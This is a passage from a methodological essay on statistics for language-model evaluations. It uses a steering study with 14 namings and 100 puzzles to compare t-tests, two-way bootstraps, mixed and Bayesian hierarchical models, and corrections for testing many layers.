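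Keeping related observations together, as *FDE-Bench* does, accounts for dependence within a group. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* measures eight models on two groups of psychological traits, but it pools the 16 differences and flips each one separately, which gives 65,536 patterns. If a model's two differences tend to agree, the pooled test overstates the evidence. Flipping each model's pair together would leave 256 patterns. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that carry out a given task. It acknowledges the same weakness in its secondary Wilcoxon tests and bases its main conclusions on tests that keep each draw of the data together.

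*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a library that flips signs item by item and has a separate function for resampling whole groups, so the software doesn't settle the question either. Flipping the signs of the 100 puzzle averages would include the item variance but, like Clark's by-item test, leave out the variation between namings.

### Choosing what to resample

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the data as a stand-in for the population. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the data with replacement, so some observations can appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average. After several thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the averages estimates the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% is a simple confidence interval.

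A bootstrap's result depends on what the researcher resamples. Resampling the 14 condition averages treats the namings as a sample and the puzzles as fixed. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, do the reverse for a benchmark of image tasks. They keep the tasks fixed and resample the test items separately within each task. They point out that this misses any correlation between tasks. When tasks share items, resampling the items once and using the same set for every task preserves the correlation.

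The table shows these schemes applied to the same worked example, with 14 namings and 100 shared puzzles. The true standard error for puzzles and namings in general is 1.31 points.

| What the researcher redraws | Typical standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Namings only | 0.81 |
| Puzzles, separately in each naming | 0.84 |
| Puzzles, the same draw in every naming | 1.28 |
| Namings and puzzles | 1.70 |

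Redrawing only the namings gives a standard error slightly smaller than the t-test's 0.84, because the bootstrap divides by 14 and the t-test by 13. Neither standard error includes the item variance. Redrawing puzzles separately in each naming uses all 1,400 scores but does no better, because it treats each naming's copy of a puzzle as a different puzzle.

### Resampling conditions and puzzles together

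Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied the last scheme in the table for data such as film ratings, where each customer rates many films and each film has many raters. Applied to the steering study, it works as follows.

1. Arrange the scores in a grid with a row for each naming and a column for each puzzle. Each cell holds the steered score minus the baseline score.
2. Draw 14 rows with replacement.
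3. Separately draw 100 columns with replacement, and use the same columns for every row.
4. Fill a new grid with the scores where the drawn rows and columns cross. If a naming comes up twice and a puzzle three times, their shared cell appears six times.
5. Average the new grid, and repeat from step 2 several thousand times.

No version of the bootstrap gets the variance exactly right for such a grid. McCullagh proved this in 2000, even for the average of a complete grid with equal variances. Owen's scheme errs on the side of caution. With K conditions, n items and the three variances from the earlier decomposition, its variance for a large complete grid is about

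(1 + 2/n)σ²_cond/K + (1 + 2/K)σ²_item/n + 3σ²_res/(Kn)

The true variance has the same three terms with multipliers of 1. The condition and item terms are therefore nearly right when there are many items and conditions, but the residual term is three times its true size. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), which extends the method to data with more than two crossed factors, likewise finds that it usually overestimates the variance.

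Owen calls the method mildly conservative as long as the residual doesn't dominate. The residual hardly matters in the film data, where a typical rating shares its film with tens of thousands of others, but it matters a lot when a model gets one pass-or-fail attempt at each puzzle. In the worked example, 90% of the variance of a single score is residual, so the bootstrap standard error is 1.70 points instead of 1.31, and a two-tailed 5% test would give false positives only about 1% of the time. If the residual variance were 0.01 instead of 0.0899, the bootstrap would give 1.12 points against a true value of 1.07. Averaging several runs of each puzzle would reduce the residual variance to the extent that it comes from chance differences between runs.

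A researcher can also correct for the excess by running a bootstrap that redraws individual cells and subtracting twice its variance from the two-way variance. Owen mentions this correction but warns that it can give a negative variance. In the worked example it gives a standard error of 1.21 points, which is slightly too low because there are only 14 namings. A simpler precaution is to report the one-way results as well. Redrawing only the namings or only the puzzles leaves out a source of variation, while redrawing both counts the residual variation too many times. The right standard error therefore usually lies between the larger one-way figure and the two-way figure, which are 1.28 and 1.70 here.

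Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed the same idea for training experiments and called it the Multi-Bootstrap. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random seeds. The seeds are the rows and the test examples are the columns. To test an intervention applied to each copy, the researcher uses each draw of seeds and examples for both the original and altered models, which preserves the pairing. The one-tailed p-value is the share of redrawn samples in which the improvement is negative.

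In their case study, they tried to reduce gender bias in how models link pronouns to 60 occupations by training on text with the pronouns swapped. Training from scratch on this text seemed to leave less bias than adding it at the end of training. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they redrew only seeds, 0.053 when they redrew only occupations, and 0.132 when they redrew both. The last increase is probably due in part to the method being conservative. But even 0.053 is about ten times the p-value from redrawing only seeds, so a researcher who treated the 60 occupations as fixed would have been far too confident about occupations in general.

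Sellam and colleagues prove that two-way resampling works as the numbers of rows and columns both grow, and *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves a similar result for a wider range of statistics. Fourteen namings are a small number for such theorems, and the bootstrap has no equivalent of the t distribution's wider cut-offs for small samples.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a model's preference between two names changes during training, had only three or four sentence templates. It resampled templates and then items within each template, but also reported intervals from resampling items alone, because so few templates are weak support for either result. Each item belongs to one template, so the design is nested, not crossed. In a nested design, resampling at both levels counts the item variance twice, since the group averages already vary with the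 items in them. For the original five vocabularies, each with its own puzzles, resampling both levels gives a standard error of 1.93 points, and the t-test gives 1.64. Resampling only the vocabularies gives 1.47, which is too low because there are just five. With separate puzzles and so few conditions, the t-test is the better choice.

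## Mixed models and Bayesian hierarchical models

The t-test on condition averages leaves out the variation between puzzles, while min F′ and the two-way bootstrap count the residual variation more than once. A mixed model, so called because its equation has both fixed and random effects, estimates each source of variation separately and counts it once. Fitting it requires the result for every puzzle in every naming, with and without steering, or 14 × 100 × 2 = 2,800 outcomes in the 14-naming study.

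### The equation and the formula

Each outcome is a pass or a fail, so a logistic mixed model predicts the log-odds of a pass, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of solving the puzzle. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 5% has log-odds of −2.9. For puzzle i in naming k,

log-odds = β₀ + C₀ₖ + P₀ᵢ + G₀ᵢₖ + (β₁ + C₁ₖ + P₁ᵢ)·x

where x is 1 with steering and 0 without.

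- β₀ is the log-odds of solving a typical puzzle in a typical naming without steering.
- β₁ is the effect of steering on a typical puzzle in a typical naming. This is the fixed effect that the researcher tests.
- C₀ₖ is how easy naming k is at baseline.
- P₀ᵢ is how easy puzzle i is in any naming.
- G₀ᵢₖ is how easy this puzzle is in this naming, beyond what the other terms predict.
- C₁ₖ is how much more steering helps in naming k than in a typical one.
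- P₁ᵢ is how much more steering helps on puzzle i than on a typical one.

C₀ₖ, P₀ᵢ and G₀ᵢₖ are random intercepts, which move the baseline up or down. C₁ₖ and P₁ᵢ are random slopes, which change the effect of steering. The software treats each set as draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. In the notation of R, a widely used statistics language, the model is

`correct ~ steered + (1 + steered | naming) + (1 + steered | puzzle) + (1 | naming:puzzle)`

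In each bracket, the 1 stands for an intercept and "steered" for a slope. The first two brackets also allow the intercept and slope to be correlated, because steering might help more in namings that are hard without it.

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) gives a rule for choosing these terms. A unit needs a random intercept if it contributes more than one observation, and a random slope if it contributes more than one observation under each treatment. Each naming and each puzzle has many outcomes with steering and many without, so both need slopes. Each naming–puzzle pair has one outcome with steering and one without, so it gets only an intercept. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) explains that slope variation can't be told apart from random error without repeated observations.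 A slope for each pair would require several runs per puzzle in each naming, with some randomness in the model's answers.

Subtracting the baseline score from the steered score removes all the intercepts. What remains is the earlier decomposition of the improvement, with a_k and b_i in place of the two slopes, and a much shorter formula:

`improvement ~ 1 + (1 | naming) + (1 | puzzle)`

For a complete grid, this version needs only three quantities, called mean squares. In the earlier worked example they are, on average, 0.0999 for namings (100 times the variance of the 14 naming averages), 0.2299 for puzzles (14 times the variance of the 100 puzzle averages) and 0.0899 for the residual. The squared standard error is

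(0.0999 + 0.2299 − 0.0899) / 1,400

which gives 1.31 points, the true value. Subtracting the residual once corrects the double counting in min F′.

### Leaving out the slopes

Many researchers include random intercepts but no random slopes. Intercepts account for some puzzles being harder than others, but comparing each puzzle with its own baseline already does that. Without random slopes, the model assumes that steering helps equally in every naming and on every puzzle, so it treats the 1,400 improvements as independent. The standard error in the worked example falls from 1.31 points to 0.85. When the true average effect is zero, a one-tailed 5% test then gives a false positive 14% of the time, and a two-tailed test 21%.

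With 1,000 puzzles per naming, the one-tailed rate rises to 18%, compared with 10% for the t-test on 14 averages. The more elaborate analysis is worse here because it omits both kinds of slope, while the t-test omits only the slope for puzzles. Adding a slope for namings but not for puzzles reproduces the t-test.

Barr and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated psychology experiments with 24 people and either 12 or 24 items. Each person saw items under both treatments, and each item appeared under both. They drew the variances at random from wide ranges and generated 100,000 datasets for each setting. These are the results for 12 items.

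| Analysis, two-tailed 5% test | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Min F′ | 2.7% | 33% |
| Mixed model with all slopes | 5.9% | 46% |
| F1 (averages for each person) | 17.6% | 64% |
| Mixed model with intercepts only | 44.0% | 85% |

The 85% power in the last row is inflated by a 44% false-positive rate. When Barr and colleagues tightened the threshold to bring false positives down to 5%, power fell to 38%, below the 43% of the model with all slopes. The false-positive rate is so high because treatment effects in these simulations varied between people and items about as much as single responses varied by chance. The effects in the worked example vary much less.

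Evaluations of language models still use the intercepts-only structure. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares versions of Google's Gemini on 428 items in nine subtests, with random intercepts for subtest and item. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a random intercept for each prompt to test the effect of features such as web search. Web search probably helps with some prompts much more than others, and a new version of Gemini probably improves more on some subtests than on others. If so, the intercepts-only models give intervals that are too narrow for claims about new prompts or new kinds of test, though they may be adequate for claims about the ones tested.

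### Maximal or parsimonious models

Barr and colleagues recommend the maximal model, which includes every random effect that the design allows. They argue mainly that the design, not the data, determines which observations depend on each other. A small dataset may show no slope variation because it has too little power to detect it. They also worry that choosing the random slopes after seeing the data lets researchers pick whichever model gives a significant result.

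Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, reply that this protection reduces power. They simulated experiments with 50 people and 20 items in which the treatment effect didn't vary. The maximal model had a false-positive rate of 3.0% and 36% power. The intercepts-only model, which was correct in this case, had a false-positive rate of 5.1% and 46% power. They propose starting from the maximal model and removing terms that the data don't support, using a threshold of 0.2 so that doubtful terms tend to stay. When the slopes varied only a little, this procedure had more power than the maximal model, and its false-positive rate was not much above the maximal model's highest rate.

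The two papers' positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Barr and colleagues found that careful selection of random slopes keeps the false positive rate near 5%, but they thought the gain in power was too small to justify it. Matuschek and colleagues accept that ignoring substantial slope variation is dangerous. In a balanced design, the choice of slopes changes the standard error of the estimated effect but not its size.

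If steering's true effect in the worked example varied between the 14 namings with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, about as large as its average effect in the published study, the selection procedure would drop the naming slope roughly three times in four. This supports the warning about low power, but dropping the slope would raise the one-tailed false-positive rate only to about 6%, because variation between puzzles contributes much more to the standard error. Steering's effect varies enough between puzzles that the procedure would almost always keep the puzzle slope, which matters most here.

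For a test planned in advance, it seems better to keep both slopes, since the disadvantage is modest and the decision doesn't depend on the data. If the software can't fit the model, the correlations between intercepts and slopes are the first thing to drop. Barr and colleagues found that dropping them made almost no difference to false positives or power. The researcher should then code x as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1, because with 0 and 1, leaving out the correlations means assuming that namings differ at least as much with steering as without it.

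Some researchers drop the random slopes and then use a simulation to argue that this did no harm. *The pleasure of effort*, a study of people's physiological responses to mental challenges, dropped them after models that included them repeatedly failed to fit properly. The study then replaced its outcomes with random normal numbers 5,000 times and found false-positive rates of 5.2% to 5.5%. These random numbers contained no variation between people in the effect of difficulty, so the test could not have detected the extra false positives that random slopes are meant to prevent. A useful check would simulate data with plausible slope variation and an average effect of zero, and then fit the simplified model.

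### Variance estimates of zero

The model estimates how much steering's effect varies between namings by subtracting the variation expected by chance from the variation observed. With 14 namings, the observed variation is often smaller than the variation expected by chance, which would make the estimate negative. A variance can't be negative, so the software reports zero, usually with a warning that the fit is "singular".

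In the worked example, steering's true effect varies between namings with a standard deviation of 1 point. About 45% of studies would estimate this standard deviation as exactly zero, and 54% would with five conditions. A zero estimate is therefore very weak evidence that an intervention works equally well in all conditions, but the software calculates the standard error as if the effect were known to be the same in all of them.

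A sensitivity analysis is a simple remedy. Lin recommends either this or a bias-corrected method when there are few groups. In the worked example, the true standard error would be 1.28 points if the effect didn't vary between namings, and 1.51 points if it varied with a standard deviation of 3 points. Reporting both figures shows that the conclusion depends little on how much the effect varies between namings.

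Maximum likelihood, the usual default for fitting logistic models, underestimates variances when there are few groups, much as dividing by 14 instead of 13 does in the t-test. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* explains that restricted maximum likelihood (REML) reduces this bias for continuous outcomes. Pass-or-fail outcomes are harder to handle because the likelihood has no exact formula and the software has to approximate it numerically.

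### Degrees of freedom

A t-test on 14 averages has 13 degrees of freedom, but the right number for a mixed model is less obvious. Its standard error combines a naming part, estimated from 14 namings, with a puzzle part, estimated from 100 puzzles. The Satterthwaite approximation weights each part by how much it contributes. For the worked example, it gives

0.2399² / (0.0999²/13 + 0.2299²/99 + 0.0899²/1,287)

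or about 44, where 0.2399 is the combination of mean squares from the standard error. If the variation between namings dominated, the result would be close to 13. If the software estimates the naming variance as zero, the result jumps to about 100 or more, so a singular fit makes the standard error smaller and the cut-off more lenient at the same time.

The Kenward–Roger method also adjusts the degrees of freedom, and it widens the standard error to account for uncertainty in the variance estimates. *Examples Illustrating Kenward-Roger Degrees of Freedom in SPSS and R* (Newsom, 2024) recommends it for small numbers of groups, noting that it seems to do better with fewer than 50, especially fewer than 25. In linear models fitted by REML, both methods keep false positives close to 5% even in fairly small samples.

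Options for small-sample tests are less settled for logistic models. R's standard function for fitting them, glmer, reports z-tests, which treat the variances as known. According to *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, a t-test becomes necessary below about 40 independent observations. If variation between 14 namings were the main source of uncertainty, a two-tailed z-test at the 5% level would give false positives about 7% of the time. A simple safeguard is a t-test with degrees of freedom equal to the number of conditions minus one, though this is slightly too cautious when puzzles contribute much of the uncertainty.

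This problem also qualifies the advice to use maximal models, because a model with the right terms can still give too many false positives if the test's cut-off assumes a large study. When Matuschek and colleagues reduced their simulation to 30 people and 10 items, and used a likelihood-ratio test without a small-sample correction, the maximal model gave too many false positives over most of the range they tested.

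### Log-odds and accuracy points

A logistic model estimates effects in log-odds, which don't convert to accuracy points at a fixed rate. Suppose steering adds 0.19 to the log-odds in every vocabulary. This raises accuracy from 5% to 6% in the gardening vocabulary, and from 48% to about 53% in the vocabulary with the higher baseline. The effect is the same size in log-odds, but nearly five times as large in the second vocabulary when measured in accuracy points.

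Whether steering helps on average can depend on the scale. If it adds 0.5 to the log-odds in the gardening vocabulary and subtracts 0.5 in the other, the average effect is zero in log-odds. But accuracy rises by 3 points in the first vocabulary and falls by 12 in the second, an average loss of 4.6 points. A test of β₁ and a t-test on accuracy gains therefore have different null hypotheses.

β₁ describes the effect on a given puzzle in a given naming, not the effect on overall accuracy. If puzzles differ greatly in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds, an effect of 0.2 on each puzzle changes the log-odds of the overall accuracy by only about 0.1, because steering barely changes accuracy on puzzles that the model almost always or almost never solves.

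A researcher can convert a logistic model's results to accuracy points by predicting each puzzle's chance of success with and without steering, subtracting, and averaging the differences. If the claim is about average accuracy and the grid is complete, the linear model for improvements estimates this change directly. Its standard error is valid even though each improvement can only be −1, 0 or +1. The logistic model is more useful when the data are unbalanced, when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, or when the question is how difficulty changes the effect.

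### Priors and partial pooling

A Bayesian hierarchical model can use the same equation, but it adds a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, which represents how plausible different values are before the data are seen. Combining the priors with the data gives a posterior distribution, from which the researcher can calculate the probability that the average effect is positive. Standard deviations often get a half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. For example, a half-normal prior with a scale of 2 points implies that the standard deviation of steering's effect across namings is probably below 4 points.

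With this prior, the model averages over all plausible values of the variation between namings instead of using a single estimate, which could be zero. Some uncertainty therefore always remains.

The model also pulls each condition's estimate towards the overall average, which is called partial pooling. The share of its own deviation that a condition keeps is

σ²_cond / (σ²_cond + σ²_res/n)

With the variances from the worked example, this is 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.0899/100), or 10%. If the average gain is 1.6 points and one naming gained 6, the estimate for that naming is about 2.0, so most of its apparent advantage was probably luck. With 1,000 puzzles, the estimate would keep 53% of the deviation because the measured gain would be more reliable. Partial pooling helps identify which vocabularies respond best to steering, but in a balanced design it hardly changes the estimated average.

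How much the prior matters depends on the number of conditions. The table shows the probability that the true average effect is negative, using a simple Bayesian model of the condition averages with two priors for how much the effect varies between conditions. The model fixes the chance variation at the earlier figures of 7.8 squared points for the five hypothetical vocabularies and 5.6 for cross-naming steering at layer 40.

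| Data | Prior scale of 1 point | Prior scale of 10 points | One-tailed p from the t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 vocabularies, mean gain 4.0 | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.036 |
| 14 namings at layer 40, mean gain 1.43 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.021 |

The prior makes little difference with 14 namings, but with five it changes the probability by a factor of almost 20. This is partly because the five gains vary more than would be expected by chance, and the narrow prior largely rules out the natural explanation for that extra variation.

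Neither row allows for shared puzzles, and when a model does, its conclusion can depend entirely on the prior. The 14 averages alone contain no information about how much steering's effect varies between puzzles, so a model fitted to them returns its prior on that variation. If the effect's standard deviation between puzzles is 10 points, as in the worked example, the probability of a negative effect at layer 40 rises from about 2% to about 12%. With the full grid of results, the 100 puzzles would give a good estimate of this variation, and the prior would hardly matter.

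*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fits a Bayesian model with half-normal priors to the scores of seven language models in 63 languages. The data are quite informative about how much languages differ, but much less informative about how much language models in general differ, because there are only seven. The choice of prior can therefore heavily affect the estimated variation among models while having very little effect on the estimated variation among languages.

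### HiBayES

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute offer Bayesian hierarchical models as a general method for AI evaluations, with software to fit them. They argue that t-tests become unreliable with fewer than about 20 to 30 data points per group, and that hierarchical models remain stable at these sample sizes because they share information between groups. They expect such small datasets to become common because one task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

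They give three examples.

- They estimated the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The results were 47% (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% (83% to 85%). The overall estimate fell midway between the two, whereas a plain average of all the answers would favour reasoning because it has more questions.
- They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Both t-tests and the hierarchical model favoured GPT-4o on a coding benchmark and a reading benchmark.
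- They tested four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, at different levels of reasoning effort. Most tasks were all or nothing: a model passed every attempt or failed every one. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted this pattern better than an ordinary logistic one. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it didn't clearly help o1 on hard tasks.

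None of these examples tests the claim about fewer than 20 data points. The first two have hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark. The third has only about ten runs per task, but 11,650 observations in all. To support the claim, the team would need to simulate small datasets with known true values and count how often the intervals contain them.

A more specific concern is the prior on the standard deviation between domains. In the first example, it is half-normal with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 accuracy points near 50%, yet the two domains lie about 0.9 on either side of their midpoint. The example had thousands of answers, enough to outweigh the prior. With 20 questions per domain and a between-domain standard deviation of 0.1, each estimate would keep only about 5% of its distance from the overall average. The estimates would be stable, as promised, but largely because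 the prior had removed the difference between coding and reasoning.

Luettgau and colleagues respond to the general charge of subjectivity by arguing that researchers state their priors openly, so others can criticize them, and can check what data a prior predicts before fitting the model. This is a good reply, and researchers running small studies could apply it by reporting the result under both a narrow and a wide prior, as in the table above.

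They overstate some of their case against t-tests. They list equal variances as a requirement, but a one-sample t-test doesn't need them, by Bakirov and Székely's theorem. They also conclude that two models perform equally well if the narrower interval lies entirely within the wider one. This rule is unsafe because it would treat a model known only to score between 30% and 90% as equivalent to one known to score between 50% and 55%.

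### The NIST results

Keller and colleagues tested logistic mixed models on a much larger dataset, with 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). They compared the mixed models with "regression-free" methods, which average the question scores directly.

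For generalized accuracy, the three methods gave similar estimates on GPQA-Diamond but intervals of different widths. The simplest method, which calculates a standard error from one overall set of question scores, gave the widest intervals. A regression-free method that used several runs per question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. NIST considers all three methods valid, but the mixed model requires more assumptions. For example, a standard logistic model assumes that question difficulties follow a normal distribution in log-odds. The reliability of the extra precision depends on such assumptions, and NIST limits its conclusion to models that are "well specified".

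The mixed model also gives information that a plain average can't. It showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks with average scores of about 83%, it separated variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. Results on word problems about tables varied more from question to question, while results on logical fallacies varied more from run to run. An evaluator could use this to decide whether to add questions or runs.

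These results support using mixed models for benchmarks with many questions, but they provide little evidence about interventions tested in a dozen conditions. NIST estimated accuracy, so it didn't face the difficult part of the steering analysis, which is estimating from only 14 namings how much a treatment effect varies.

### Whether 14 conditions are too few

These models are hard to fit on small datasets and even harder to check. Fourteen naming slopes are too few to show whether slopes in general follow a normal distribution. Pass-or-fail outcomes add to the difficulty because, as Barr and colleagues point out, each carries less information than a continuous measurement, and probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to model. Their simulations used continuous outcomes, and they concede that the results may not carry over. Luettgau and colleagues themselves describe quality control for Bayesian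 models as demanding, because a researcher has to check several diagnostics to confirm that the fitting procedure worked.

Bayesian fitting removes some of these obstacles, since priors usually allow even a maximal model to converge. But Matuschek and colleagues question whether fitting an overly complex model makes sense, and a successful fit can hide that the data contained almost no information about some of its terms. Comparing the prior and posterior for each standard deviation reveals this, because the two look the same when the data added nothing.

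The t-test on condition averages is simpler than the mixed model, needs no diagnostics and never fails to run, but it makes stronger assumptions. Using it for a claim about new puzzles assumes that steering's effect is the same for every puzzle. The mixed model estimates how much the effect varies from 100 puzzles, which is enough to do so reasonably well. It is weakest at estimating the variation between namings, where both methods rely on the same 14 numbers.

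For a complete grid like that of the steering study, the linear model for improvements avoids most of the difficulty. It has one fixed effect and three variances, and can be fitted in a spreadsheet. The logistic and Bayesian versions can serve as checks. If they agree with the linear model, the choice of model matters little. If they don't, the researcher should find out whether the cause is the log-odds scale, a prior or a variance estimated as zero.

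## Testing many layers and settings

The analyses so far take one set of condition averages at a time. A steering study usually produces many sets, one for each combination of layer, strength and kind of vector the researcher tries. Kharlapenko and colleagues published tests of refined vectors in eight settings, each combining one layer with one kind of vector. If steering did nothing and the eight tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) that at least one was significant at the 5% level.

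### Two error rates and three corrections

A family of tests is the set over which a researcher wants to limit false positives. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) describes several quantities to limit, two of which are in common use. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, where the share counts as zero if nothing is significant.

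Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient than controlling the familywise rate, but only when some of the effects are real. If steering does nothing in any setting, every significant result is a false positive, and the two rates are equal. Controlling the false discovery rate suits studies that map where an effect appears, because one or two false positives on such a map do little harm. Leckie and colleagues controlled it when they tested, at every second layer, whether a model's activations differ before it switches to a new group of animals. The familywise rate is better to control when the question is whether steering helps at all, because a single false positive can give the wrong answer.

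Three standard corrections work from the raw p-values, here for eight tests.

- Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by 8.
- Holm multiplies the smallest by 8, the next by 7, and so on down to 1. It then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it.
- Benjamini–Hochberg multiplies the smallest by 8/1, the next by 8/2, the third by 8/3, and so on. It then lowers any adjusted value that is higher than the one after it.

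Bonferroni and Holm control the familywise error rate regardless of how the tests depend on each other. Holm rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so it is the better default. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. The table shows all three applied to the published one-tailed p-values.

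| Layer and vector | Raw p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, cross-naming | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.117 |
| 20, in-naming | 0.042 | 0.336 | 0.294 | 0.117 |
| 20, cross-naming | 0.044 | 0.352 | 0.294 | 0.117 |
| 50, cross-naming | 0.075 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.150 |
| 30, cross-naming | 0.139 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.222 |
| 40, in-naming | 0.274 | 1 | 0.822 | 0.358 |
| 30, in-naming | 0.313 | 1 | 0.822 | 0.358 |
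| 50, in-naming | 0.365 | 1 | 0.822 | 0.365 |

None of the eight results is significant at the 5% or 10% level after any of the corrections. With two-tailed tests, the smallest Holm-adjusted p-value would be about 0.34.

### Which tests belong to the family

Correcting for eight tests is debatable. The paper's list of experimental settings has eight layers (1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60), but the table of tests covers only four. Testing both kinds of refined vector at all eight layers would make 16 tests, and Bonferroni would turn 0.021 into 0.336. The researchers have an argument for leaving out the first three layers, which is that even random vectors raised accuracy there, perhaps by disrupting the words' usual meanings. A gain at those layers would therefore be little evidence about refined meanings. That argument doesn't cover layer 60, which the table also omits.

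One could also defend a smaller family of tests. If the theory is mainly about cross-naming vectors, the family would be the four tests of those vectors in the table, and the smallest Holm-adjusted p-value is 0.084. The layer 40 result would stay below 0.05 under Bonferroni only if the family had at most two tests, and it's hard to see which two those would be.

Medical researchers have the same argument about trials that compare several treatments with one control group. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that a correction should not be required when the treatments are distinct. Wason and Robertson (2020), in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, propose controlling the false discovery rate as a compromise. According to Nguyen, Kästel and colleagues (2026), in *The use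 of complex clinical trials*, the US Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't recommend a correction when one trial tests several treatments for a disease, since these resemble separate trials, but it does want one for several doses or formulations of the same drug.

Testing several layers seems much more like testing several doses of one drug than testing different drugs, because a gain at layer 20, 30, 40 or 50 would have supported the same conclusion, that refined vectors help. A reasonable rule is to count every test that would have led to the claim the researcher wants to make. By that rule the family includes at least eight tests, and more if gains at the early layers or in the trial runs with other mixing scales could have counted as successes.

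Nguyen and colleagues also found that European regulators generally accepted uncorrected tests in exploratory trials. The steering team calls its findings preliminary, which is a fair reason to publish uncorrected p-values, but readers still need corrected ones to judge whether steering works.

### Why the layers rise and fall together

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence between tests, so they can be too strict when the tests tend to agree. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against Bonferroni for this reason when comparisons share items. The eight steering tests share both their puzzles and their baseline. In any one naming, the improvements at layers 20 and 40 are S₂₀ − B and S₄₀ − B, where S₂₀ and S₄₀ are the steered scores and B is the unsteered score. The two improvements are correlated because they share B.

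Suppose each score has independent chance variation with the same variance, σ². Each improvement then has variance 2σ². Any two improvements share the same B, so their covariance is σ² and their correlation is σ²/(2σ²) = 1/2. This is the setting of Dunnett's test, a 1955 method for comparing several treatments with one control. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko (2026), in *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures*, show that the correlation remains 1/2 when the data come in blocks, such as namings, that differ in difficulty.

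The true correlation could be higher, for example if some namings respond well to steering at every layer. Even a correlation of 1/2 considerably changes the false-positive rates, which are shown below for eight one-tailed 5% tests when steering has no effect.

| Result | Independent tests | Correlation 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one significant | 34% | 22% |
| At least two significant | 6% | 9% |
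| At least three significant | 0.6% | 5% |
| All eight means positive | 0.4% | 11% |

False positives are less frequent with a shared baseline, but they come in clusters. The steering study's three significant results and eight positive means are therefore much less remarkable than they would be in independent tests. If steering made no difference, each of the nine runs (one unsteered, eight steered) would be equally likely to have the lowest score. The unsteered run would then score lowest, making all eight means positive, one time in nine, or 11%.

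The gains are also small enough that an unlucky baseline run could explain them. On average, the eight settings solved 15 more puzzles than the baseline, out of 1,400. If about 10% of puzzles change outcome between any two runs, the baseline's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 8 puzzles, so a shortfall of 15 would be unusual but not extraordinary.

Dunnett's test takes the correlation into account. For eight one-sided comparisons at the 5% level, Ivanchenko and Yamnenko give cut-offs of 2.759 with 10 degrees of freedom and 2.559 with 20. Interpolating gives about 2.67 for the 13 degrees of freedom in the steering study, compared with about 2.90 for Bonferroni. The largest published t, 2.25, is below both. Dunnett's test also assumes that all comparisons are equally variable, but the standard deviations in the steering study run from 2.3 to 4.8 points.

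### The max-statistic procedure

A researcher who has every naming's improvement in every setting can use the max-statistic procedure, which Westfall and Young introduced in 1993, to avoid assumptions about the correlation. The procedure estimates from the data how large the largest statistic from several related tests tends to be by chance. It works well with the sign-flip test.

1. Make a table with a row for each of the 14 namings and a column for each of the eight settings, and enter the improvements.
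2. Calculate t for each column.
3. Give every naming a plus or a minus sign, and apply it to the whole row, so that a naming's improvements change sign in all eight settings together.
4. Recalculate the eight t statistics and write down only the largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for all 16,384 patterns of signs, including the original one.
6. The adjusted p-value for a setting is the share of patterns whose largest t is at least as high as the t observed for that setting.

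Flipping whole rows is essential because it preserves the correlation between settings. If two layers always gave identical results, their columns would stay identical under every flip pattern. The larger of their two t statistics would then equal either one, so the procedure would make no correction for the second layer, whereas Bonferroni would double the p-value. Flipping each layer separately would break the match between the columns and treat the second layer as another chance of a false positive.

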